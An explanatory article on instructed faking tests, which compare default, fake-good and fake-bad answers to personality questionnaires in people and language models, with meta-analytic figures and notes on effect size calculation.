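# Instructed faking tests of AI self-presentation: comparing default, fake-good and fake-bad answers

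## The design and the two questions it answers

In an instructed faking test, researchers give the same questionnaire under different instructions and compare the answers. Psychologists use it to find out how far people can skew their answers to a personality questionnaire to look better or worse. Researchers have since run versions of it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

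A single questionnaire item illustrates the idea. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of statements that researchers assemble into questionnaires, includes "Get stressed out easily". Respondents rate how accurately it describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Suppose a woman chooses 4 when told to be honest, 1 when told to make the best possible impression, and 5 when told to appear unwell. The 4 is the tester's best evidence of how she sees herself. The 1 shows that she knows which end of the scale looks good and can shift her answer towards it. It reveals almost nothing about how easily she gets stressed, because a placid person given the same instruction would also choose 1. The 5 shows that she can shift her answer the other way too, though her honest answer left room to move only one point.

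Instructions in published studies are about as blunt. In *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests*, participants in one session were asked to describe themselves "as you really are and not as you want to be". In another session, three weeks apart, they imagined applying for a job they really wanted. To study faking bad, Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, asked people to imagine wanting welfare benefits they did not deserve and to fill in a doctor's health questionnaire so as to appear depressed. Faking bad can therefore mean making a poor impression or appearing impaired, and the two may produce different answers. Someone feigning depression has good reason to report low moods but not to endorse another IPIP statement, "Insult people".

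Geiger and colleagues define faking in people as an intentional distortion of answers to reach a goal such as a job or a diagnosis. That fits a real applicant better than it fits a volunteer in an experiment, who distorts answers because a researcher asked. Applied to a language model, the word should imply even less about intention. In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) point out that nobody can be sure whether a model's answers come from self-reflection, from language processing without awareness, or from chance. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, apply the human design to seven models and explicitly decline to read the results as intentional impression management. A model's "fake-good answers" are the answers it gave after an instruction to look good. Similarly, "self-presentation" in people means shaping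 what one says about oneself to create an impression, but for a model it describes the answers and leaves intention open.

### Questionnaires, traits and desirability

Testers use several statements to measure each trait. The 50-item questionnaire on the IPIP site has ten for each of five traits, mixed through the list so that respondents attend to the content of each one. Some statements count towards the trait and others count against it, and the scorer reverses the answers to the second kind before adding up. This partly protects against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content. The extraversion scale has five statements in each direction, so a respondent who agrees with everything scores in the middle. On the emotional stability scale, however, eight of the ten statements count against the trait, so the same respondent would look anxious.

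Likert items, which are statements rated one at a time on a numbered scale, are easy to fake because a respondent can claim every good quality and deny every bad one. In a forced-choice item, the respondent instead chooses which of two or more statements describes them best. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, pair "Get stressed out easily" with "Find it difficult to get down to work" and ask which is more accurate, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. Both statements look about equally bad, so neither choice flatters the respondent. But a preference between two statements gives only relative information, and totals made by counting choices do not allow valid comparisons between respondents. Okada and colleagues therefore estimate a latent score, a trait level that they infer from the whole pattern of answers using a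 statistical model.

Most questionnaires in this field measure the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (proneness to stress and negative feeling). The scales are supposed to be neutral descriptions, but people prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four, as Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. The usual fake-good profile follows from that preference.

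The Dark Triad consists of three traits that people judge harshly. Popa and colleagues describe Machiavellianism as strategic manipulation and lying for long-term gain, narcissism as grandiosity and a sense of entitlement, and psychopathy as impulsivity with a lack of empathy. Low scores are favourable, so a fake-good instruction should lower all three.

Social desirability is how favourably people in general judge a trait or an answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes the psychologist Allen Edwards, who introduced the notion in 1953 as the relationship between the judged desirability of a trait and the probability that someone will endorse it. Because desirability is a property of the statement and the probability of endorsement is a property of the respondent, a tester who wants to study the respondent needs separate ratings of the statements.

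Okada and colleagues obtained such ratings from two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). To check whether the models could judge what people admire, they had both rate 100 trait adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95. "Respect others" scored 9.00, "Cut others to pieces" 1.00, and "Get stressed out easily" 1.93. But "Don't talk a lot", which counts against extraversion, scored 4.98, almost exactly neutral. A respondent who wants to look good has a clear reason to agree or disagree with the first three statements but almost none with the last, so a small shift on an extraversion scale may partly reflect which statements the tester chose.

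The answers that a particular situation rewards can also differ from those that are generally desirable. Geiger and colleagues observe that faking good for one job differs from faking good for another. A job that involves dismissing staff, for example, might seem to favour a hard answer over a kind one. Some model studies therefore use implicit framing, in which they describe a situation where some answers are advantageous but give no instruction to fake.

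### How far instructions move the answers, and where the answers start

For a language model, the design can answer two questions. One is how far instructions can move the model's self-report. This is measured by the shift, the difference between the score under a faking condition and the baseline score. A large shift means that the questionnaire score depends heavily on what the prompt asks for, which is a problem for anyone using such scores to compare models. But a model can shift its score a lot and still fake poorly. Geiger and colleagues separate the extent of faking, which compares faked answers with honest ones, from faking ability, which compares faked answers with the best possible profile for the purpose.

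The other question is how close the model's default answers already are to its fake-good answers. If a model describes itself as calm, diligent and kind by default, and an instruction to impress changes little, then those answers already resemble its fake-good ones. Whether that resemblance shows a built-in tendency is a separate and difficult question, which arises only once the resemblance is established.

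The gap between a model's default and fake-good scores means little without a fake-bad score to show how far the model can move. Suppose two models both score 2.0 for neuroticism by default on a five-point scale, and 1.5 when told to fake good, so the gap is half a point for each. When told to fake bad, model A scores 4.8 and model B only 2.2. Model A's default score is therefore about 85% of the way from its fake-bad score to its fake-good score, while model B's is less than 30% of the way. Model B's faking range is also only 0.7 points, so it would be unwise to read much into where its default score falls within that range.

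The fake-bad condition also helps explain why a fake-good instruction might produce no change. The default score may already be at the favourable end of the scale (a floor effect, when that end is the bottom), or the model may be giving the same answer whatever the prompt asks. A large fake-bad shift rules out the second explanation. Popa and colleagues met a version of this problem with psychopathy, on which several models started near zero and could hardly score lower. When they later told the models outright to look bad, scores rose substantially, which showed that the models could give other answers.

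*Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* tested faking in both directions in people. All participants first completed an extraversion scale under standard instructions. Two days later, 86 faked high scores to win an attractive job, 88 faked low scores to avoid an unattractive one, and 86 answered under standard instructions again. The last group shows how much scores drift without instructions to fake. Many studies of models use only part of this design. Okada and colleagues, for instance, compare honest and fake-good instructions but have no fake-bad condition, so their data can show movement towards the favourable end but not where the honest scores fall in the full range from fake-bad to fake-good.

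### Default, honest and persona baselines

Studies of AI models use different baselines. Some use default answers, which the model gives under only the questionnaire's standard instructions. Others use honest-instruction answers, which it gives when explicitly asked to answer truthfully, or persona answers, which it gives when told to respond as a described character. A shift from one baseline is not interchangeable with a shift from another.

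Default and honest-instruction conditions can also overlap. The sample instructions on the IPIP site, which researchers have used in dozens of published studies, already tell respondents to describe themselves "as you honestly see yourself" and promise absolute confidence. A model given only this text is answering under both the questionnaire's standard instructions and a request for honesty. The baseline prompt used by Popa and colleagues promises that the answers are private and that no answer is right or wrong, but it never asks for the truth. Instructions in human experiments vary as well. In *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives*, Monaro, Mazza and colleagues (2021) asked for complete sincerity and warned that the questionnaire could detect faking. A study would have to test more than one wording to find out whether any of these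 additions changes a model's answers.

Personas introduce a larger difference. Okada and colleagues wrote 50 fictional characters with known Big Five levels and had each model answer as each character, once honestly and once to impress. Knowing the levels let them check whether a questionnaire format still recovered the character's profile. Without that check, a format might appear to resist faking only because it pushed every answer towards the middle. But they drew the characters from a distribution centred on the average, so many were anxious, careless or disagreeable and had plenty of room to improve. The shift between the two sets of answers therefore measures how far an instruction to look good overrides an assigned character. It does not show how the model would have answered with no character assigned.

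A model's answers under a persona can differ widely from its default answers. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) includes two control conditions on a questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms. With a healthy persona, the scores of four models clustered near the bottom of the scale. With no persona, the scores spread over nearly the whole scale because the models differed from one another. The healthy persona would therefore have been a very poor substitute for some models' defaults.

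### How a model takes a questionnaire

The researcher sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, one or more statements and the response scale, and asks for only a number in reply. Okada and colleagues accept only whole numbers from 1 to 7 and resend the prompt when the output contains anything else. Each new session starts without memory of the previous one. People remember what they have just answered, so Monaro and colleagues had half their participants fake first and half answer honestly first, and showed an unrelated video in between. Earlier statements can still affect a model's answers if they stay in the prompt. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 described itself more favourably when twenty statements shared a prompt than when each came alone. The IPIP site advises that slight variations in procedure have little effect on substantive results for people, but researchers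 cannot assume the same for models.

A model may give different answers to the same prompt because its output usually involves some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so researchers repeat the test. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) collects 27 answers per item from each model, using three system prompts (the background instructions that precede a conversation), three temperatures and three runs of each combination. Repetition gives a steadier average, but twenty runs of one model are closer to one person answering twenty times than to twenty people. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, three OpenAI models each took a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. The standard deviation of their neuroticism scores, a measure of spread, ranged from 0.20 to 0.39 points, compared with 0.88 among human respondents. A shift that is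 very large relative to the spread of a model's own runs can therefore be modest relative to the spread among humans.

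## Experiments in which people were told to fake

Psychologists have been trying to detect faked questionnaire answers for more than a century, and they first used instructed faking mainly to develop ways of detecting it. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long set of true-or-false statements that clinicians gave to psychiatric patients, made the problem pressing because patients could hide or invent symptoms. In 1946 Paul Meehl and Starke Hathaway published their work on the K factor, a score for defensive answering that clinicians could use to correct the test's other scores. Three years later Cofer, Chance and Judson had students take the MMPI normally and then again while faking, some to look good and some to look disturbed. Comparing the two sets of answers showed which statements might help detect faking.

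The revised MMPI still includes the K scale, which Monaro and colleagues count among the scales for detecting people who underreport their problems. But many such scales include items about admirable but unlikely conduct, such as never swearing, and a scrupulous person may get a high score by answering honestly. In *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, Röhner, Thoss and Uziel review evidence that these scales often measure real conscientiousness, agreeableness or self-control. One set of favourable answers therefore cannot show that a person is faking, which is a good reason to collect a second set.

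Adrian Furnham's work in the 1990s focused more on what fakers can do than on catching them. *Faking Personality Questionnaires* (1990) dealt with people fabricating different profiles for different purposes. *Knowing and Faking One's Five-Factor Personality Score* (1997) applied the method to the Big Five. Employers were using such questionnaires to choose staff, so it had become worth knowing how much faking could change the scores, even apart from detecting it.

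### One experiment in full

Jie Liu and Jinfu Zhang's *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests* follows the usual modern pattern. Liu and Zhang recruited 568 undergraduates at four Chinese colleges, who received extra credit. The students filled in a paper questionnaire in their classrooms, rating 40 IPIP statements, 20 about conscientiousness and 20 about neuroticism, from 0 (very inaccurate) to 4 (very accurate). Half the statements on each scale were reverse-scored, so rating them as accurate lowered the score for that trait.

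About half the students, chosen at random, answered honestly first, and the others faked first. The instructions to answer honestly added that there were no good or bad answers. The instructions to fake told students to present themselves as the hiring organization would like, "regardless of your truthful opinions". Three weeks later each student answered again under the other instructions. The order made no significant difference.

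Under the faking instructions, average conscientiousness rose from 2.33 to 2.45 and average neuroticism fell from 1.71 to 1.65. The effect size d, which is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, was 0.24 for conscientiousness and -0.13 for neuroticism. Both shifts were in the favourable direction and statistically significant, as even small shifts can be with about 500 people. But they were very small for students who had just been told to disregard the truth. Average conscientiousness rose by only 7% of the 1.67 points that separated it from the top of the scale.

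### Larger shifts in the meta-analyses

Most experiments find much more faking. In 1999 Viswesvaran and Ones published a meta-analysis of how far people can fake a questionnaire of rated statements, averaging the results of many studies. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, compared those averages with their own for forced-choice questionnaires. The table gives both sets of averages, separating experiments in which the same people answered honestly and faked from those that compared an honest group with a faking group. Positive values are shifts in the favourable direction, and emotional stability is neuroticism reversed.

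| Trait | Rated statements, same people | Rated statements, two groups | Forced choice, same people | Forced choice, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

When people are told to fake good on rated statements, their scores shift by roughly half to nearly one standard deviation. When the same people answer twice, emotional stability and conscientiousness shift most, probably because it is easy to guess what an employer prefers on both. These are also the two traits for which testing the same people twice gives a clearly larger shift than comparing two groups. The design makes little difference for extraversion and agreeableness. The averages come from fairly few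 people. For example, the same-person figure for openness is based on nine samples with 259 participants in total.

The forced-choice columns cover questionnaires on which respondents can raise their score on one trait without lowering it on another. Martínez and Salgado also analysed fully ipsative questionnaires, on which respondents rank every statement in a set, so that the scores for different traits depend on one another. In six small samples of people who answered both ways, conscientiousness rose by 1.08 standard deviations and extraversion by 0.87, while agreeableness fell by 0.49. Plausibly, people who could not claim every virtue gave up the one they thought an employer would value least. Forced choice can therefore reduce faking and also change which traits people fake.

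*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) included only studies that had used matched questionnaires in both formats, which reduces the risk that other differences between studies distort the comparison. Faking raised average scores by 0.75 standard deviations on rated statements and by 0.41 on forced choice. On traits that were desirable in the particular context, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.75 puts the average faker above about 77% of honest respondents, and an increase of 0.99 above about 84%. Because of the matching, these are the most useful human figures to compare with results from language models. The 0.99 figure is the fairer comparison when a model has been told which job or purpose to fake for.

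Speer and colleagues also found that scores from the two formats correlated at 0.73 when people answered both honestly, but at 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice version. Faking therefore changes how people rank as well as how high they score, which worries employers who hire from the top of the list.

All these estimates are valid only if people in the honest condition answered honestly. An earlier meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow found a forced-choice shift of only 0.23 for conscientiousness and less for the other traits. Martínez and Salgado object that a single military study supplied more than 120,000 of the participants. People in its "honest" condition took the questionnaire alongside tests used for real selection, and nobody told them that the questionnaire was for research only. Many probably believed that their answers counted. If both groups were trying to impress, the small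 gap between them is weak evidence that the format resists faking.

### Why Liu and Zhang's students moved so little

A shift of 0.24 is about a quarter of the 0.89 that Viswesvaran and Ones found for conscientiousness in experiments of the same design. Such a low result is unusual, but Martínez and Salgado also cite averages by Salgado that are as low or lower. For rated statements, again from people who answered both ways, the averages were 0.13 for conscientiousness and 0.24 for emotional stability, based on four or five samples with at most 607 people.

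Lack of room on the scale cannot be the explanation, since the students left most of that room unused. Weak motivation is more likely, because the students earned their credit however they answered and no real job depended on the result. The spread of their scores also suggests weak motivation. Martínez and Salgado report that faking normally raises the average and narrows the spread, because people converge on the same ideal, but among Liu and Zhang's students the standard deviation for conscientiousness rose from 0.48 to 0.51. Individual changes averaged 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If those changes follow a bell curve, about four in ten students described themselves as less conscientious when told to impress an employer. Some of that is ordinary drift over three weeks, but so many declines would be unlikely if the whole class had been trying to get hired.

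The rules for cleaning the data may have contributed. Liu and Zhang excluded anyone who used only one or two of the five response options throughout, which is normally a sign of carelessness. But a thorough faker would also use only two options, choosing 4 for every flattering statement and 0 for every unflattering one. Of the 568 students, 69 are missing from the conscientiousness analysis, compared with 21 from the neuroticism analysis. Some of them were missing because they had not given an identifying number, so the number of fakers excluded is unknown.

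Liu and Zhang fitted a statistical model that gives each statement a location on the trait being measured and assumes that people agree most readily with statements close to their own level. In this model, faking appears as a change in a statement's apparent location. Ten statements on the neuroticism scale moved significantly, six in one direction and four in the other. Liu and Zhang suggest that students disagreed about how an attractive applicant should answer, so that the changes partly cancelled out in the total. On the conscientiousness scale, only three of the 16 statements that they could analyse moved significantly, all in the same direction.

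Testing conditions also affect faked scores, even when the instruction is the same. Monaro and colleagues describe earlier MMPI experiments in which people faking good under time pressure produced more exaggerated scores than those who could take their time. In one of these experiments, time pressure had no such effect on honest respondents. Fake-good scores depend on how participants understood the request and how hard they tried, and both can differ between experiments.

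### Faking bad

People with a motive to look bad are mostly found in clinics and courts. Martínez and Salgado give the example of someone who simulates a disorder to support a legal case, and they leave such faking out of their averages because it isn't relevant to hiring. They also criticize Nguyen and McDaniel's earlier meta-analysis of forced-choice questionnaires for putting fake-good and fake-bad data into a single category. An average of the two cannot show how far people's scores move in either direction.

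Unlike research on job tests, research on malingering (feigning illness for gain) aims to help clinicians tell feigners from real patients, so accuracy of detection matters more than the size of any shift in answers. Monaro and colleagues report studies that used mouse movements, recorded while people answered questions about their symptoms, to identify those simulating depression or amnesia with 80 to 90% accuracy. In related work with questions about people's own lives, honest respondents moved the cursor fairly directly to their answer, while liars tended to start towards the true answer and then swerve. These results show that feigning can be detected, but they don't include a figure comparable to the 0.75 for faking good.

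The extraversion experiment that Röhner, Thoss and Uziel reanalysed is closer to the design used with language models because people faked the same scale in both directions. The researchers looked at the pattern of answers across individual statements, since earlier work had shown that people change some answers a lot and leave others unchanged. Using machine learning, they could partly predict people's self-monitoring scores, which measure the tendency to adapt one's behaviour to the situation, from their faked answers. They mostly could not predict scores for impression management, the habit of presenting oneself favourably. This suggests that people given the same faking instruction answer differently, and that these differences are related more to adaptability than to a general wish to look good.

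*Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* found that participants could change their Dark Triad scores when asked. It argues that because these traits are unpleasant, people have both more opportunity and more motive to fake. But someone whose honest score is already near the minimum has far more room to look worse than better.

The same imbalance is milder on Big Five scales, where people answering honestly already describe themselves somewhat favourably. Liu and Zhang's students had an average honest conscientiousness score of 2.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, which left 1.67 points above it and 2.33 below. If every student had gone to the end of the scale in each direction, the fake-bad shift would have been 40% larger than the fake-good shift for conscientiousness and about a third larger for neuroticism. People could therefore shift further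 when faking bad than when faking good without being any better at it or more willing to do it. Only a difference well beyond those proportions would need another explanation.

Most people stop far short of the end of the scale, at least when faking good. On this scale, the 0.89 standard deviations that Viswesvaran and Ones found would amount to about 0.43 points, roughly a quarter of the room available. A ceiling therefore does not explain where the average person stops, though it does limit people whose honest scores are already high.

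### What people can do and what applicants do

Instructed faking measures people's ability to fake. Participants have permission to lie and face no consequences if caught, which removes the usual reasons for restraint. A real applicant wants the job, but may be held back by conscience, concern for their reputation or fear of being found out.

Field studies suggest that these restraints have some effect. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.45 standard deviations on conscientiousness, 0.44 on emotional stability, 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. Martínez and Salgado give the agreeableness figure from the same study as 0.16. The differences in conscientiousness and emotional stability were between half and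 three-quarters as large as the shifts in the instructed experiments, and those in extraversion and openness were about a fifth as large. For some jobs, such as sales, the order of traits by size of difference changed substantially, which suggests that applicants concentrate on the traits they think the job requires.

Fear of detection seems to reduce faking. Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, had Canadian military trainees answer a personality questionnaire as if they were still trying to get in. The trainees had a goal but were not told to lie, so this role-play falls between a faking instruction and a real application. One warning was that the questionnaire could detect faking, that recruiters might check the trainees' answers with references, and that trainees might have to defend those answers to an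 officer. It reduced faking, measured by how often a trainee chose the most favourable answer. A standard warning, a warning about later consequences and an appeal to morality had no effect.

Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring. They followed 5,266 people who were rejected for a job and applied for it again six months later. These people had good reason to present themselves better the second time, yet on each of the five scales, no more than 5.2% improved their score, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Only three people changed on all five scales by more than measurement error would explain.

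This is strong evidence that rejected applicants do not change their approach, but weaker evidence that they were honest to begin with. Both questionnaires were part of a job application, so someone who had already given the most favourable answers they dared would have no reason to change them six months later, and would look as consistent as an honest person. Testing their honesty would require answers from the same people when nothing is at stake.

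*Do applicants fake?* (2007) reports that comparison. The researchers asked people who had applied for a job to complete the same questionnaire again, this time honestly. Between 30 and 50% had scored higher as applicants, depending on the minimum difference the researchers counted. Monaro and colleagues cite surveys in which up to 63% of applicants admitted faking on personality tests, and more admitted playing down faults than exaggerating good qualities.

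Hogan Assessments' *how to defend personality measurement* also takes the sceptical side, arguing that the tendencies psychologists call self-deception and impression management are as stable and heritable as other traits and help to predict job performance. On that view, part of what looks like faking is personality. The argument has some support from evidence that impression-management scales measure real traits, though Hogan, as a test publisher, has an obvious interest in making it. It also does not explain why the same person's score would fall once the job is no longer at stake.

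Some comparisons between groups also show much larger differences than Birkeland and colleagues found. Anglim and colleagues (2017) gave a 200-item questionnaire to 1,613 job applicants and 1,613 participants in low-stakes research. The applicants scored higher by 0.73 standard deviations on extraversion, 0.86 on honesty-humility (sincerity and a lack of greed) and 1.06 on agreeableness. These differences are as large as the typical shifts when people are told to fake. But comparisons between groups cannot separate faking from real differences between applicants and other people. Real differences can also hide some of the applicants' faking. Many studies compare applicants with current employees, who have already passed a selection process and may really be more conscientious than the average applicant.

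The best evidence therefore comes from studies that test the same people twice. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled 20 studies in which people answered once as real applicants and once with little at stake. People's scores were moderately more favourable when they answered as applicants. The shifts were 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness, according to *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), an article by the test provider ITB Academic Tests. The shift was larger in studies where people answered as applicants first, as in *Do applicants fake?*. This may be because people who have already described themselves honestly find it harder to give a very different account later.

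These figures are smaller than the shifts seen when the same people answered under instruction, 0.54 for extraversion and 0.89 for conscientiousness, but the gap is narrower than Birkeland and colleagues' results would suggest. Taken at face value, the figures imply that real applicants, whom nobody had told to fake, went about two-thirds of the way from their honest score to a fake-good one on conscientiousness, and about four-fifths of the way on extraversion. These ratios are rough because the samples and questionnaires differ.

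## How the shift and the closeness are calculated

Dividing the applicants' shift of 0.59 by the instructed fakers' 0.89 makes sense only if both figures are in the same unit. Effect sizes from different experiments are often in different units, even when researchers call them all d. Language models complicate the comparison further because it is unclear who the respondents are.

The raw shift is the change in score, measured in points on the questionnaire's own scale. If neuroticism falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the raw shift is -0.8. To compare several traits, Okada and colleagues flip the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive number always means movement in the favourable direction. Anyone who knows the scale can interpret a raw shift, but raw shifts from questionnaires with different scales can't be compared directly, because half a point is an eighth of the distance from 1 to 5 and only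 a twelfth of the distance from 1 to 7.

Cohen's d solves this by dividing the shift by the standard deviation of scores across respondents. A half-point shift gives a d of 1.0 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and a d of 0.5 if it is 1.0. Each condition has its own standard deviation. For people who answer twice, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) generally recommends the average of the two. When the experiment itself may change the spread, another option is to use the baseline standard deviation alone. The choice matters here because faking usually narrows the spread. For example, if the shift were 0.5 points and the standard deviations were 0.6 for honest answers and 0.4 for faked ones, the average would give a d of 1.00 and the baseline would give 0.83. The baseline is probably the better choice for faking, because it reflects how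 much people differed before anyone told them to fake.

### Why d_z is not d

When the same respondents answer under both instructions, researchers can also calculate a shift for each respondent. Dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts gives d_z. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure, which compares the average shift with how much the shifts vary between respondents.

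The two measures are related through r, the correlation between respondents' scores in the two conditions. If both conditions have the same standard deviation, SD, then the standard deviation of the shifts is SD × √(2(1 - r)), and so:

d_z = d / √(2(1 - r))

With a d of 0.5 and an r of 0.8, the divisor is √0.4, or 0.63, and d_z is 0.79. The same d would give a d_z of 0.35 if r were 0, 0.50 if r were 0.5, and 1.58 if r were 0.95. The average shift is the same in all four cases. A high correlation only means that respondents keep their order and move by similar amounts.

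Textbook examples show how much d and d_z can differ. In Lakens's invented ratings of two films, the averages differ by one point. This gives a d of 1.13 if different people rated each film, and a d_z of 1.50 if the same ten people rated both, with a correlation of 0.73. A small dataset of reaction times in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* has a correlation of 0.95, so a d of 0.31 corresponds to a d_z of 0.96. The difference is smaller for Liu and Zhang's students, whose d of 0.24 for conscientiousness corresponds to a d_z of 0.27, which implies a correlation of about 0.6.

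Some statisticians regard d_z as an overestimate because the correlation makes an effect easier to detect without making it larger. Lakens finds it defensible in some situations, and researchers need it when planning how many people to test. But it is not comparable with a d from another design.

Okada and colleagues calculate d_z for each language model from latent scores across 50 personas. They use the human averages from Speer and colleagues as a descriptive benchmark, but warn that the human studies used varied questionnaires and scoring methods. A model's d_z also cannot be compared directly with a human d because the units differ. Converting one into the other requires the correlation between conditions and both standard deviations, which readers could calculate from the data Okada and colleagues have published.

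The same problem affects Okada and colleagues' thresholds. They treat a d_z of up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against a format with one above 0.5, following Cohen's labels for small and medium effects. If the honest and faked scores correlated at 0.8, a d_z of 0.5 would correspond to a d of only 0.32. A less precise questionnaire also lowers d_z, even if the average shift stays the same, because it adds noise to each persona's shift. They collected 60 answers per persona with rated statements but only 30 with forced choice, so any difference in d_z between the formats could partly come from a difference in precision.

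The human averages may not all be in the same unit either. Martínez and Salgado calculated d from means and standard deviations where a study reported them, and otherwise converted the t statistic. Dividing the t from a same-person experiment by the square root of the number of participants gives d_z, not d. According to *Publication bias in psychology*, surveys of effect sizes often use d_z because the original studies don't report what is needed to calculate d. This could account for part of the gap between same-person and two-group experiments. Viswesvaran and Ones found overall averages of 0.70 for same-person experiments and 0.50 for two-group experiments, and a correlation of about 0.75 would turn a d of 0.50 into a d_z of 0.71. But there is no gap for extraversion and agreeableness, so the unit is probably not the whole explanation.

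### Who the respondents are when there is only one model

The "spread between respondents" is how much individual people differ. A single model has no such spread, but a researcher can create one in several ways.

One option is to run the model repeatedly. The spread is then the model's own inconsistency, which is usually small. Among the three OpenAI models mentioned earlier, the smallest spread was 0.20 and the largest was 0.39, so a half-point shift in neuroticism gives a d of 2.5 or 1.3, respectively. With the human spread of 0.88, the same shift gives a d of 0.57. Raising the temperature setting would probably make the runs more varied and so reduce d, although the model would be no harder to influence. If a model gives identical answers every time, it has no spread, so d cannot be calculated.

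Repeated runs also have no natural pairs. The seventh honest run and the seventh faked run share only their number, so the correlation across such pairs should be close to zero. With equal spreads, d_z would then be about 0.71 times d, so using it would lower the reported effect size without good reason.

Personas form pairs because the same description precedes both sets of answers, but the researcher decides how much the personas differ. Okada and colleagues drew their characters' trait levels from a bell curve and took the correlations between traits from human data, a sensible way to imitate a population. If they had made the characters half as varied, the same raw shift would have given roughly twice the d.

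d_z also depends on how the model treats the personas. Suppose two models raise their average agreeableness by one point when told to impress. One raises every character's score by almost the same amount, so its shifts have a standard deviation of 0.25. The other gives every character the same ideal answers, so unpleasant characters rise a lot and pleasant ones hardly at all, and its shifts have a standard deviation of 1.0. The first model has a d_z of 4.0 and the second 1.0, even though the second model's answers no longer reflect its assigned characters at all and the first model's preserve the differences between them.

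The raw shift avoids these difficulties, as long as the study also states the length of the scale. The most transparent way to compare a model with people is to divide the model's raw shift by the standard deviation of honest human scores on the same questionnaire, so that the model's shift and the human shift are both measured in human standard deviations.

### A closeness index

None of these measures shows where the default score lies between the two faked ones. For that, a simple ratio is enough:

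closeness = (default - fake-bad) / (fake-good - fake-bad)

The closeness is 0 if the default score equals the fake-bad score and 1 if the default score equals the fake-good score. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Fake-bad | Default | Fake-good | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.92 |
| Extraversion | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
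| Neuroticism | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.76 |

For agreeableness, the default score is 3.3 points above the fake-bad score and the fake-good score is 3.6 points above it, so the ratio is 3.3 / 3.6, or 0.92. The same formula works for neuroticism because both differences are negative and the signs cancel. The ratio uses only average scores, so it doesn't require interpreting the spread between respondents.

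This index is an illustration, not an established psychometric measure. It can also fall outside its limits. For example, if the default agreeableness score were 4.9 and the fake-good score 4.6, closeness would be 1.09. That might happen if the fake-good instruction described a job in which a little toughness seemed useful.

The three values average 0.78, but a reader can't tell from the average that this imaginary model describes itself as much less sociable than it could. Cronbach and Gleser (1953), in *Assessing similarity between profiles*, warned that reducing a set of scores to an index loses information, and that the result is a relative measure of similarity, not an absolute one. A closeness of 0.92 shows where the model's default agreeableness score falls between its fake-bad and fake-good scores, which depend on how the researcher worded the faking instructions. It does not mean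 that 92% of the model's agreeableness is faked.

### Comparing whole profiles

Researchers often compare whole personality profiles instead of single traits. The most familiar method is to correlate the two sets of scores. In *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, Budescu (1980) follows earlier psychologists in separating a profile into its level (the average score), its scatter (how much the scores vary around that average) and its shape (which traits are higher and which lower). A correlation is unaffected by level and scatter, which is a serious drawback in a faking experiment because looking good on every trait at once mainly changes the level.

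The next table shows an extreme case, again with invented scores from 1 to 5. Emotional stability replaces neuroticism so that high scores are favourable on every trait.

| Trait | Fake-bad | Default | Fake-good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Agreeableness | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Emotional stability | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

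The default profile correlates perfectly (1.00) with both the fake-good and the fake-bad profile, even though every default score is two points below its fake-good counterpart and closeness is 0.33 for every trait.

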